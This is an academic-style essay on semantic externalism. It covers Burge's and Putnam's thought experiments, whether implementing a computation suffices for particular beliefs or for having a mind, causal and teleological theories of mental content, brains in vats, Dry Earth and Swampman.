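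Burge admitted that the line between conceptual and empirical mistakes is fuzzy, and suggested that a conceptual mistake is roughly one that people correct with a dictionary. Wikforss replies that lexicographers also revise definitions when medicine advances, so a different dictionary entry doesn't prove a different meaning.

Sawyer answers that another of Burge's examples involves no mistake about words. In a 1986 paper, Burge described a man who knows how people use "sofa" and can pick out sofas reliably, but comes to suspect that they are really works of art or religious artefacts, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He proposes sensible tests of this theory. In the imagined situation, the man has the same inner history, but the objects that look like sofas really are works of art or religious artefacts, which Burge called "safos". The man then has true beliefs about safos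 and none about sofas. Sawyer concludes that the things a concept refers to help determine which concept it is. The example no longer isolates the community's role, since the objects differ too, and Sawyer allows that "broad physical externalism" may be a better name for what it supports.

Segal would ask the man whether a long upholstered seat, made purely for sitting, would be a sofa. If he says no, then he doesn't mean sofa by "sofa", and Burge has misdescribed his belief. But someone who is willing to test his theory presumably allows that sofas could turn out to be furniture, so he might well say yes.

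*Perfect Thinkers, Perfect Speakers and Internalism about Thought Content* (Angelova-Elchinova, 2023) discusses a later paper in which Wikforss pointed out that a word can apply to different objects without changing its meaning. If every sofa were made of leather, "sofa" would still mean what it does now. To show that our word wouldn't apply to safos, she argued, an externalist must again assume that people can have thoughts they don't fully understand.

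Angelova-Elchinova accepts this and sees nothing wrong with the assumption. Her example is Martha, a ten-year-old who swims with dolphins, knows a lot about them and says they are her favourite fish. If having a concept required complete mastery, Martha would have no thoughts about dolphins. But Wikforss could reply that Martha understands the concept well enough and has made an empirical mistake about dolphins.

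Burge later said that his arguments share a structure, which depends on people being able to think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, opponents must therefore somehow deny that our knowledge of our thoughts, or of what makes them possible, is incomplete. That is unfair to Wikforss, who grants that Alf is wrong about arthritis and disputes only what his word means in the other community.

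Sawyer also has a simpler answer, which doesn't depend on the sofa example. Burge devised the thought experiment, so he can stipulate that each community is right about what its own word applies to. Wikforss had anticipated this and objected that Burge can't stipulate facts about a language while relying on our intuitions about actual English. But Burge needs only one realistic pair of communities, and two groups could plausibly draw the boundaries of a disease or a cut of beef in different places without either being wrong about medicine or butchery. Wikforss says that Alf has the ordinary concept because he mostly uses the word correctly. He would also mostly use it correctly in the other community, where the word applies to more things, so by her test he would have a different concept there even though his inner life was the same.

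## What two systems running the same computation must share

In Burge's two communities, Alf has the same inner history, including any computation his brain runs, but different beliefs. If Burge was right, running that computation isn't enough to make someone believe that they have arthritis. Running a computation might still be enough for having beliefs of some kind, or a mind.

Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, calls Putnam the father of the doctrine that mental states are computational states, and also holds him largely responsible for its demise.

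### From externalism to a limit on computation

Even very simple machines can have the same inner workings but different contents. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, imagined a company that makes answering machines for single people, with the message "I love you. Please leave a message." The Isle of View Hotel then orders a machine that answers with the hotel's name. The technicians point out that they can send the same model, because the two messages sound alike. The machines are physically identical, but because of the hotel, the same sounds mean "I love you" on one machine and "Isle of View" on the other.

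An answering machine has no beliefs, and its sounds mean something only because people use it. The argument about beliefs needs the twins:

1. Which computation a system implements, and which of its states the system is in, depend only on the system's inner causal organization and condition.
2. Two systems can match in these respects and have different surroundings.
3. In some such pairs, one system believes that water is wet and the other doesn't, because their surroundings differ.
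4. So no computation suffices for believing that water is wet.

For the argument to work, the two systems must be in the same state as well as run the same program, because two phones can run the same chess program and be in the middle of different games. If their states differed, the systems might have different beliefs just because they had different things in memory, which has nothing to do with externalism. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, likewise counts two systems as functional duplicates only if they share a detailed organization and are currently in the same state.

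Premise 1 follows from his account of implementation, but some philosophers reject it. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla (2016) holds that a system implements a certain elevator program only if it has a door and can travel between two floors.

Premise 2 doesn't require the twins to match molecule for molecule. In *Narrow content functionalism and the mind-body problem*, Taylor (1989) described a "fraternal" Twin Earth, functionally identical to ours but different in its molecules, and used it to argue against the view that a belief's causal profile determines its content.

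Premise 3 is where externalism comes in. Anyone who thinks that XYZ is water will reject it for this example.

One pair of twins shows only that Adam's own computation doesn't suffice. To conclude that no computation does, externalists need a suitable twin for every possible believer. A chemist who thinks of water as H₂O is a harder case than Adam, because her twin's world would also need lookalikes for hydrogen and oxygen, and the more physics she knows, the more physics that world has to imitate. It isn't obvious that every believer could have such a twin. But even if some couldn't, the exception would be of limited importance if computation guaranteed beliefs about water only in people who knew a great deal of physics.

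### Some belief, or the belief that water is wet

Two claims about computation are easy to confuse. The general claim is that some computation guarantees that whatever implements it has beliefs of some kind. The specific claim is that some computation guarantees one particular belief, such as the belief that water is wet. Let I(x, C) mean that x implements computation C and is in the right state, let B(x, p) mean that x believes that p, and let □ mean "necessarily". Then the claims are:

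- General: ∃C □∀x (I(x, C) → ∃p B(x, p))
- Specific, for a given p: ∃C □∀x (I(x, C) → B(x, p))

In words, the general claim is that there is a computation C such that, necessarily, for anything that implements C, there is something it believes. Because "there is something it believes" comes after "for anything that implements C", different implementers may believe different things. In the specific claim, p is fixed from the start, so every implementer must have the same belief. (C ranges over computations that something could run. A computation that nothing could run would "guarantee" every belief, but only because it had no implementers.)

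Similarly, any house built from a blueprint must stand on some plot of land, but the blueprint doesn't settle which plot. Proving that no blueprint guarantees a house in Vermont would not prove that a house can stand without land.

To refute the specific claim about water, externalists need, for each computation, a possible implementer that doesn't believe that water is wet. Twin Adam is such an implementer of Adam's computation. But a counterexample to the general claim would need to have no beliefs at all, and Twin Adam believes that twater is wet. Putnam's and Burge's stories don't contain anyone without beliefs. In Burge's, the twins' beliefs differ, so each twin must have some.

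Refuting the specific claim for one belief also doesn't refute it for every belief. Perhaps no computation guarantees a belief about water, but some computation guarantees the belief that two and two make four.

### Why organization might be enough for a mind

Chalmers offers an argument for the general claim. He calls a property an organizational invariant if every change that preserves a system's causal organization also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one that does the same job. Most properties are not organizational invariants. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane can have the same organization on the ground as it had in the air. Being a tube of toothpaste is not one either, because replacing the toothpaste with peanut butter could preserve the tube's causal organization.

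Chalmers argues that most mental properties are invariants, and gives separate arguments for two kinds. One kind, which he calls psychological properties, includes learning and believing. These are defined by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause. Two systems with the same organization have the same pattern of causes and effects inside them, so they should share these properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes that this step assumes the functionalist view that causal roles make psychological states what they are. Chalmers takes this view from David Armstrong and David Lewis.

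Phenomenal properties are the ways experiences feel, and Chalmers doesn't think causal roles define them. He asks us to suppose that a brain and a silicon system with the same organization have different experiences. We could turn one into the other by replacing a few neurons at a time. Along the way there would be two systems that differed in less than a tenth of their parts but had different experiences. If we installed the second system's silicon circuit in the first, alongside the neurons it would replace, and added a switch between them, flipping the switch would change the experience, say from red to blue. But the organization would stay the same, so the subject's reactions and dispositions would too, and the subject couldn't notice the change, even if we flipped the switch back and forth. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the brain and the silicon system must have the same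 experiences.

If a property depends only on causal organization, some computation can guarantee it. A combinatorial-state automaton can specify the organization, so anything that implements the automaton has the property too. This works if each part has only finitely many states that matter, which Chalmers thinks likely because brains are too noisy to rely on infinite precision.

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) accepts that computation can explain how a thinker works but denies that it can make one. A computer model of a furnace can represent the furnace's causal structure perfectly without heating a house. Harnad thinks the feeling involved in thought may, like heat, depend on physical processes that a computation can describe but not produce. He objects that the only reason the subject in the switching story can't show that anything has changed is that Chalmers stipulated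 the same inputs and outputs for the circuits.

The furnace comparison is weaker than the objection to the switching story, because Chalmers already agrees that temperature isn't an invariant, and the question is whether thought is like temperature. Harnad's reasons don't depend on a thinker's surroundings, so even if they could show that the general claim is false, Twin Earth would not be the reason.

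### The exception for the environment

Chalmers exempts some mental properties because they depend partly on the environment, including knowledge and, "on some construals", belief. Belief is also one of his examples of a property defined by its causal role, but he adds that systems with the same organization share their psychological properties only if they are suitably related to their environments. If a belief is about water partly because water normally causes it, then its causal role extends beyond the skin, and the computation captures only the part inside.

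Knowledge and belief depend on the environment in different ways. If you know that it is raining and someone instantly moves you to a place where it isn't, you no longer know that it is raining where you are. But when Adam steps off a spaceship on Twin Earth, he still has beliefs about water, at least at first. To see how his beliefs depend on his surroundings, we have to compare him with a duplicate who has lived among different things.

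Chalmers holds that artificial intelligence needs computation to supply only the internal contribution to the mind, "the same contribution that the brain makes". The environment supplies the rest for brains and programs alike. Burge's mackerel example supports this. Twin Adam has an exact physical copy of Adam's brain, but no beliefs about mackerel. So replacing "implements computation C" with "has a brain in physical state N" throughout the argument gives the conclusion that no brain state suffices for a belief about mackerel. Nobody infers from this that brains can't have beliefs, and it would be just as wrong to infer that programs can't.

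John Searle argued that implementing a program isn't sufficient for having a mind, because programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantics, and syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. Externalism seems to support the last premise, at least for beliefs about water, but neurons aren't sufficient for those beliefs either. Chalmers also points out that only the program is syntactic. A running implementation is a physical system whose voltages affect one another, much as neurons do, and it can also have causal relations with water.

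Externalism supports the conclusion that dependence on surroundings is no reason to rank brains above programs, but it doesn't show that computation contributes as much to a mind as the brain does. Suppose that a silicon system has the same organization as Adam's brain but feels nothing, as Harnad would allow. Then Adam's brain contributes something to his mind that the computation doesn't, even though neither fixes what his word "water" refers to. The claim that they contribute equally therefore depends on the argument for organizational invariance.

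### Beliefs that might not depend on surroundings

Chalmers has a test for which words are open to Putnam's argument. He calls a word Twin-Earthable if someone could use it, without deferring to anyone, while a twin used the corresponding word with a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but he thinks "zero", "two", "and", "cause" and "friend" are not, at least in their core uses.

Logical words are good candidates for escaping the argument. Someone who understands "and" is prepared to infer "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and to put the two back together. These are transitions between inner states, which are just what a computation specifies, and it is hard to see how a different liquid in the lakes could affect them. Small numbers look similar. To say that there are exactly two moons is to say that there is a moon, and another moon, and no others, which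 takes only logic and the concept of a moon. (The concept of a moon may well depend on the surroundings, so a belief escapes only if all the concepts in it do.)

Deference makes even these cases disputable. If other people used "zero" for something else, someone who half understood the word and relied on them would mean something else by it too. Chalmers concedes that the meaning of almost any expression, including "zero", may depend on other people in this way when a speaker uses it deferentially, so his test excludes such uses. He denies that all uses are deferential and holds that a speaker's functional organization and experience determine which ones are.

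If he is right, a computation could guarantee a thought about zero by guaranteeing that the thinker doesn't defer. But Chalmers defines a deferential use of a word as one whose reference depends on how others use the word, and reference may depend on the community whatever the speaker's attitude, as Dummett thought. Two systems running the same computation could then differ in whether their thoughts depend on other people. I(x, C) would not settle this for "zero", so the specific claim would fail. A more secure example would be someone who worked out arithmetic alone, as McKinsey's Arthur worked out the concept of arthritis.

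A different objection is that nothing physical settles which mathematical rule a thinker follows. Kripke pointed out that an adding machine can process only a limited range of numbers before it breaks down, so its physical behaviour also fits a rule that agrees with addition up to that point and differs afterwards. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues more generally that no physical thing follows a logical or mathematical rule because of its physical properties alone. If this is right, adding facts about physical surroundings won't settle the rule either, and brains again have no advantage over programs.

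Justin Fisher has argued that physical duplicates could differ in any mental property. Chalmers describes his example of two species that evolved in different environments. In one, pulses of cosmic rays arrive every hundredth of a second, and the brains of the "pulselings" need these pulses in order to work normally. The other species' brains work normally only without them. For a moment, a pulseling driving a car could have a brain physically identical to that of a member of the other species playing the saxophone. Their mental lives would presumably be entirely different, so even the meaning of "and" could vary between physical duplicates.

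Chalmers accepts this conclusion about momentary physical duplicates. But the two brains would go on to do different things, so they don't have the same functional organization and aren't running the same computation. Fisher's example therefore doesn't undermine the claim that a computation could guarantee a thought about zero, but it does show that "inner causal organization" must include how the parts would behave under the conditions immediately around them. It also gives computation a small advantage over the brain, since systems that share a computation must have matching dispositions, which a momentary physical match doesn't guarantee.

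Thoughts about oneself raise a different problem. As with Putnam's Oscars, each twin's thought "I have a headache" is about himself, so no computation guarantees a belief about Adam. But a computation might guarantee that whoever runs it thinks of himself *as himself*. Whether the twins then share a content depends on whether we individuate contents by whom they are about or by how the thinker thinks of that person. The problem also arises without the word "I". Chalmers imagines twins who are each the only conscious inhabitant of their own world. Each can use the phrase "the only conscious being" to refer to himself, though none of its words is Twin-Earthable. He suggests comparing meanings instead of extensions, so that the twins' phrases match.

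The general claim may also depend on whether some contents require no connection with things outside the thinker. If every content required one, a system with the right organization but no such connections would believe nothing, so no computation would guarantee that a system running it has any beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could exist, and discuss the cases of brains in vats and Swampman, a duplicate of a person that forms by chance and has no past. The general claim would still hold if every system running the computation had to have at least one particular belief, such as a simple belief about numbers.

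Suppose that Adam and Twin Adam run the same computation, and that Burge is right about what they believe. The argument then has these consequences for Adam's mental properties:

| Adam's property | Does Twin Adam share it? | Could a computation guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Having a mind | Yes | The argument gives no reason to doubt it. Harnad doubts it on other grounds. |
| Having some belief or other | Yes | Possibly, unless there could be a computational duplicate that believed nothing. |
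| Having a state that sends him to the tap when he is thirsty | Yes | Yes, if the state is defined by its inner causes and the movements it produces. |
| Believing that two and two make four | Yes, if neither depends on other people for the concepts | The argument leaves it open, but deference and the problem about rules make it disputable. |
| Believing "I have a headache" | He thinks of himself in the same way, but he is a different person | Possibly, if contents are ways of thinking. No, if the belief has to be about Adam. |
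| Believing that water is wet | No, he believes that twater is wet | No, and an exact copy of Adam's brain couldn't guarantee it either. |

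## What connects an inner state to its object, and what follows when there is no history

If Burge is right about Twin Earth, it shows that surroundings help fix what Adam's beliefs are about, but not how. Adam's thoughts about water have many causes, including the glass he drinks from, the light that enters his eyes and the parent who taught him the word. A theory of content has to explain why the thoughts are about water rather than one of these other causes.

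The simplest causal theory, on which a symbol means whatever causes it, makes mistakes impossible, because anything that causes the symbol becomes part of its meaning. Suppose a creature has an inner symbol, H, that is normally caused by horses but sometimes by a cow on a dark night. We would naturally say that H means *horse* and that the creature sometimes mistakes a cow for one. On the causal theory, however, H means *horse or cow at night*, so the creature is right about the cow.

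Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that it also arises when nobody is mistaken. Mick's talk about his childhood dog may remind Scott of his own childhood cat, but Scott's symbol for cats doesn't therefore mean *cats or talk of dogs*.

### Naming a thing and passing the name on

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke proposed that a name's use begins with a baptism, in which someone gives the name to a thing, often by pointing. Speakers then pass the name on, each intending to keep its reference. On his account, a later speaker refers to the thing originally named, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false. Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger".

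He was writing about public words, so let H be the symbol the creature uses when it understands the word "horse". H then refers to horses because people long ago applied an ancestor of that word to horses. The cow doesn't affect what H refers to, because those people were not naming cows.

Pointing at a horse to introduce the word "horse" (Kripke's "baptism") doesn't settle whether the word stands for horses, mammals, mares or grey things, since one animal can be all of these. The speaker could settle it by having horses in mind, but that requires already being able to think about horses, which is the ability we wanted to explain. Later speakers' intentions to keep the word's reference also have contents that need explaining. Kripke said he was offering a better picture, not a theory, and the picture is best at explaining how reference spreads among people who already have thoughts.

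A causal chain can also lead from a name back to the wrong object. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Kripke answered that speakers' present intention to talk about the island overrides their intention to preserve the old reference. Since then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists have put less weight on baptisms, partly to explain how words change meaning.

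### Carrying information

Fred Dretske tried to explain content without presupposing it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he said that an inner event of type R indicates that C is the case if and only if the probability of C given R is 1 under certain background conditions. C needn't cause R, since the two could have a common cause. If doorbells in your neighbourhood ring only when someone presses them, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels began ringing them, a ring would no longer indicate that someone is there.

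Indication alone cannot explain error. If cows at night can also set off H, the probability of a horse given H is less than 1, so H indicates only a horse or a cow at night. Dretske therefore appealed to learning. A teacher trains the creature in good light until only horses set off H, which gives H the function of indicating horses. If a cow later sets off H, this counts as an error because H fails to perform that function.

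The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two objections from Fodor to Dretske's account. The first is that learning has no clear end, so nothing marks the moment after which a cow setting off H counts as an error. The second is that a cow wandering past on the last night of training would have set off H, so we could equally say that the creature learned *horse or cow at night*. Dretske can't answer that the teacher meant it to learn *horse*, because then the teacher's thoughts would supply the content. If he says that only what actually happened in training counts, a single cow in the training period would be enough to change what H means.

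Another problem is that a state's function might be to indicate a nearer cause instead of the object itself. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down toward low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them makes them swim up and die. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Similarly, H's function might be to indicate a pattern of light on the retina, in which case H would not be in error when a cow, rather than a horse, produced that pattern. Dretske replied that some creatures can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, such as by smell or hoofprints, so there is no fixed list of nearer causes for H to mean. Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete.

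### Depending on horses

Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, needs no teacher. It starts from the observation that cows set off H only because horses do. On this theory, H means *horse* if:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything that isn't a horse actually causes H, by virtue of being the kind of thing it is, then its causing H depends asymmetrically on horses' causing H.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

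The second condition concerns what would happen if each connection broke. If horses stopped setting off H, cows at night would stop too, because they set it off only by looking like horses. If cows stopped setting off H, perhaps because the creature's night vision improved, horses would still do so. The cow connection therefore depends on the horse connection, but not the other way round, so H is an error when a cow sets it off. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell causes salivation only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean *food*.

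However, H is a brain event, so a surgeon's electrode could set it off whether or not horses could. The electrode's effect therefore doesn't depend on that of horses. The word "actually" in the second condition limits this problem, because most brains are never stimulated by an electrode, but it would be odd if a single laboratory session deprived H of its meaning. The theory also has trouble with kinds that nobody can tell apart. Anything that stopped H₂O from setting off Adam's water symbol would also stop XYZ, and vice versa. Neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other, so if both liquids were around, neither would meet the conditions.

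The problem of nearer causes also comes back. Suppose horses changed their appearance overnight and no longer set off H. The old pattern of light on the retina would still set it off, so the connection between that pattern and H doesn't depend on horses. Fodor hoped to solve this by noting that horses affect the senses in many ways, so H doesn't depend on any single pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that H may then have no basic connection at all, and so no meaning.

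Several critics also suspect that the theory is circular. It is supposed to derive meaning from the fact that a cow's power to trigger H depends on a horse's, but the obvious explanation for that dependence is that H already means *horse* and the cow looks like one. Fodor can reply that his conditions mention only laws and their dependence on one another, not what explains it. That makes the definition non-circular, but it doesn't make it any easier to believe that purely physical laws would depend on one another in this way.

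### What the symbol has been good for

According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do. In Ruth Millikan's version, a symbol's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. These systems still exist because of what they did in the past, and the symbol's content is how it had to match the world for them to do it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive because there was sometimes danger, so the splash means danger.

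Suppose our creature rides horses, and H causes it to fetch a saddle. It has kept this habit because there was sometimes a horse to put the saddle on. On Millikan's theory, H therefore means that there is a horse, and it is mistaken when a cow triggers it. Unlike Dretske's theory, Millikan's doesn't require H ever to have been reliable, even during learning. Horses only had to be there often enough to make the habit worth keeping.

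But fetching a saddle helps only if the horse isn't lame, and it's hard to believe that H means *horse that isn't lame*. The same problem arises for a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, because the snapping helped only if the fly was free of disease and no crow was standing nearby. Fodor made the more basic objection that if all the small, dark, moving things around a frog are flies, then evolution favours snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things equally, and nothing settles which of them is the content.

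The usual reply is that selection is causal. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. This rules out side effects but doesn't settle what the frog's state means, because the frog got its meal by responding to something small and dark, and the meal helped because it was nutritious. Millikan says that the state means *frog food*. Karen Neander says it means *something small, dark and moving*, since the frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value and evolution can't have selected them for a sensitivity they never had. Daniel Dennett accepts that there is no definite answer. That may be acceptable for frogs, but presumably not for people, who can think about flies without thinking about food.

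Millikan's answer can depart far from common sense, as Paul Pietroski's example of the imaginary kimu shows. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every dawn to see the red sky, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this. She thinks we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it, since a tortoise can represent food as food even though it can't see nutritional value.

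### What an interpreter would make of it

According to interpretationism, a creature believes whatever it would make most sense to interpret it as believing, given its behaviour and surroundings. In *First Person Authority*, Davidson imagined two people who speak unrelated languages and have to learn to communicate. The listener's only evidence is the speaker's sounds and the events that accompany them. Davidson argued that if the speaker's behaviour can be interpreted at all, it makes no sense to wonder whether he is getting things wrong most of the time. In a later essay, *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson suggested as a rule of thumb that if sightings of the moon, and only those, cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". He allowed for errors that an interpreter can understand.

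The creature carries a saddle across a dark field toward the cow, hears a moo and goes home. If H means *horse*, both parts of the journey make sense, because the creature thought there was a horse and then found out otherwise. If H means *horse or cow at night*, the moo gave it no reason to turn back.

The difficulty for interpretationism is that several interpretations may fit everything the creature does. W. V. Quine argued that a foreign word we translate as "rabbit" might as well mean *undetached part of a rabbit*, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Davidson accepted some of this but thought it harmless, comparing it to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That comparison works only if the interpretations state the same facts in different ways. Someone who thinks there is a further fact about whether the creature is thinking of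 rabbits will say that interpretationism has left it out.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

Suppose a system runs the same computation as an ordinary person but has the wrong past or the wrong surroundings. Its states might have different contents from the person's, or they might have no contents. Philosophers often fail to distinguish these two verdicts. Different contents, as in the case of Twin Adam, do not threaten the claim that some computation is enough for having a mind, but a lack of contents would, at least if having a mind requires having beliefs.

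Putnam's brain in a vat, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), illustrates the first verdict. The brain has spent its whole life in a vat, wired to a computer that sends it the signals it would receive from a body walking around in the world. Putnam argued that this brain can't think that it is a brain in a vat.

He began with cases of accidental resemblance. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* gives, there are no trees on Mars, and a Martian sees a blob of paint that happens to look like one. The Martian's mental image may be exactly like yours, but it isn't an image of a tree, because nothing connects it to trees. The argument then runs as follows:

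1. A word can refer to vats only if its use has some causal connection with vats.
2. The brain's use of "vat" has no such connection with real vats. At most it is connected with vats in the simulation, or with the features of the program that produce them.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it thinks that it is a brain in a simulated vat, or something similar.
4. It isn't, since its own vat is not part of the simulation. Its thought is false.

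If you are not in a vat, the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is also false when you think it, so Putnam concluded that it is false no matter who thinks it.

The second premise needs some care because the brain does have a causal connection with a real vat. The tank and the computer keep the brain alive and feed it signals. Putnam needs to say that this is the wrong kind of connection, because the tank contributes to all of the brain's thoughts and not especially to those with "vat" in them. The argument also doesn't apply to someone whose brain went into the tank last week, since that person learned "vat" in the ordinary way.

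Putnam assumed that the envatted brain is conscious and intelligent. Chalmers went further in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* and argued that most of its beliefs are true. When it thinks that there is a table in front of it, its thought is about a pattern of data in the computer that behaves as a table should within the simulation. Chalmers thinks that someone who learned they had always lived in a simulation should conclude that tables are made of bits, just as people concluded that tables are mostly empty space, and not that there are no tables, when physicists discovered this. On his view, the brain would be right that it has hands, though it would be wrong about what underlies its world.

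On most of these theories of content, an envatted brain has thoughts. The program's horse data normally activate the brain's symbol H, and its cow data sometimes do so when the simulated sun is down. Fodor's conditions apply much as they did in the field, and so does Davidson's rule about the moon, if an interpreter can read the computer's memory. It's less clear whether H means the data or the electrical signals they produce, but the same problem of nearer causes arises for ordinary brains.

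Both Putnam and Chalmers rely on the brain's signals having an orderly source. If there were no program, and random electrical noise happened to send the brain the same signals for a lifetime, there would be no horse data for H to be about. This brain is a much better candidate for a system with the right computation and no thoughts about its surroundings, though it might still have thoughts about numbers or about itself.

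### An Earth with no water

Dry Earth looks to its inhabitants just as Earth looks to us, but it has no water and no XYZ. The inhabitants are our internal duplicates, and they have a permanent illusion of a clear, colourless liquid in the lakes and taps. We have to set aside the fact that their bodies would contain water. What do they believe when they say "water is wet"?

Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know A Priori*, uses the question as part of an argument that externalism conflicts with the idea that we know our own thoughts without investigating the world. Oscar could reason:

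1. If I have the concept of water, then water exists.
2. I have the concept of water.
3. Therefore, water exists.

If Oscar knows both premises without investigation, he can also learn without investigation that water exists, which is absurd. The second premise is just the idea that he knows his own thoughts. As for the first, Boghossian asks how Oscar could have got the concept without contact with water. Its role in his thinking isn't enough, because his twin has a symbol with the same role. He didn't work out the concept from chemistry, because he doesn't know any. He might have picked it up from other speakers, but then he could prove without investigation that either water or other speakers exist, which is almost as absurd.

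An externalist could say that the first premise is true only of concepts that pick out a natural kind, and that Oscar has to look at the world to learn whether his does. *Semantic externalism and A Priori self-knowledge* (2006) describes this reply as distinguishing denoting a kind from only aiming to denote one. Boghossian objects to it with the case of Dry Earth, where "water" aims to denote a natural kind but fails to. He argues that an externalist can't say what concept the word expresses there, since no local liquid settles whether it would apply to H₂O or to XYZ. The externalist then has to say that it expresses no concept at all. Yet the inhabitants seem to reason with it well, and it explains why they carry buckets to the lake.

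Externalists have several answers. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* denies that Twin Earth supports Boghossian's first premise. The thoughts of two duplicates can differ in content because of their surroundings, even if neither needed contact with water to have the concept. Sawyer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts the whole argument and concludes that we can know without empirical investigation that water exists. The first answer is easier to believe. Chemists once had a concept of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, so everyone needs to explain how a concept can be meant to pick out a kind when there is no such kind. An externalist can say that "water" on Dry Earth is like "phlogiston" here, but must still explain what makes two such empty concepts different.

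The general theories don't help much with that work. On Dretske's theory, a symbol can't indicate water where there is none. On Kripke's, the chain leads back to a baptism in which nothing was named. On Fodor's, water would cause the symbol if there were any, but so would XYZ. An interpreter could take "water" to mean *clear liquid that fills the lakes*, which would make many of the inhabitants' beliefs false but none of them empty.

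Even if Boghossian is right, people on Dry Earth lack only one concept. They still have beliefs about buckets, taps and being thirsty, so the case gives us no reason to think they lack minds. To reach that conclusion, we would have to take away everything they might be thinking about, including their past.

### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagined standing beside a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson said that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met them, and can't mean anything by the sound "house", since he never learned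 it. He didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

It is easier to accept that Swampman recognises and remembers nothing than that he has no thoughts. Recognising and remembering require a past, much as knowing requires truth, so Swampman can do neither, but it doesn't follow that he isn't thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davidson never explained why his causal requirement should apply to every thought, and suggests that some contents may depend only on a state's role in reasoning. Swampman is prepared to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" as soon as he appears, so he may well understand "and".

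Davidson also thought the condition was temporary. He wrote in a footnote that an accidental or artificial creature could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history. Kripke's account gives a similar result for names, because Swampman can join a chain as soon as someone introduces herself. On Fodor's three conditions he doesn't have to wait, because they concern what would set off H now, and a horse would set it off in Swampman just as it would have in Davidson. One version of Fodor's theory adds that some horses must actually have caused H, so on that version Swampman must first encounter a horse. An interpreter who went only by Swampman's behaviour and present surroundings would also credit him with beliefs immediately.

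Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that what Swampman would do can't give his states content, because we would first have to decide which possible situations count. If only what will actually happen to him counts, then he can't be thinking about someone he never sees again. If anything that could happen counts, then his thoughts about a friend are also about the friend's double in Australia, because we can always imagine the double moving to Berkeley. We would also have to decide whether to include situations in which he has a telescope or visits a test site for mechanical rabbits. For an ordinary person, she thinks, history determines which situations matter, but Swampman has no history. This is a serious problem for theories that rely on dispositions, though Fodor could answer that his conditions concern which connections depend on others and don't require counting situations.

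She herself concludes that Swampman "thinks not at all". Even with time, he might not start to think, because on her view a thinker needs an evolutionary past as well as a personal one. Nothing in Swampman's head is there *for* forming beliefs, so nothing makes one way of using his brain correct and another incorrect. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) reports that the overwhelming majority of teleosemanticists likewise take biological functions to depend on history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's naturalistic colleagues did not accept teleosemantics.

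Defenders of teleosemantics have tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman thinks. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it hasn't failed at anything, though we are tempted to call it broken because it looks designed. We could likewise be mistaken about Swampman. One can agree about the gauge, however, and still feel that Swampman is different, because he seems to have experiences. If he has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that is an intentional state. Dretske answered that Swampman has no experiences either, which keeps his position consistent.

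Other defenders say that the intuition doesn't matter. In 1750 people would have called XYZ water, and on Putnam's account they would have been wrong, because what water is depends on its hidden nature. Thinking may also have a hidden nature, one that lies in the past. Millikan supports this with an argument about kinds. We can learn about other humans by studying one because humans have copied their genes from common ancestors and natural selection has kept them similar. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure. So Davidson belongs to one kind with you and another with Swampman, but no kind that science could study includes both you and Swampman.

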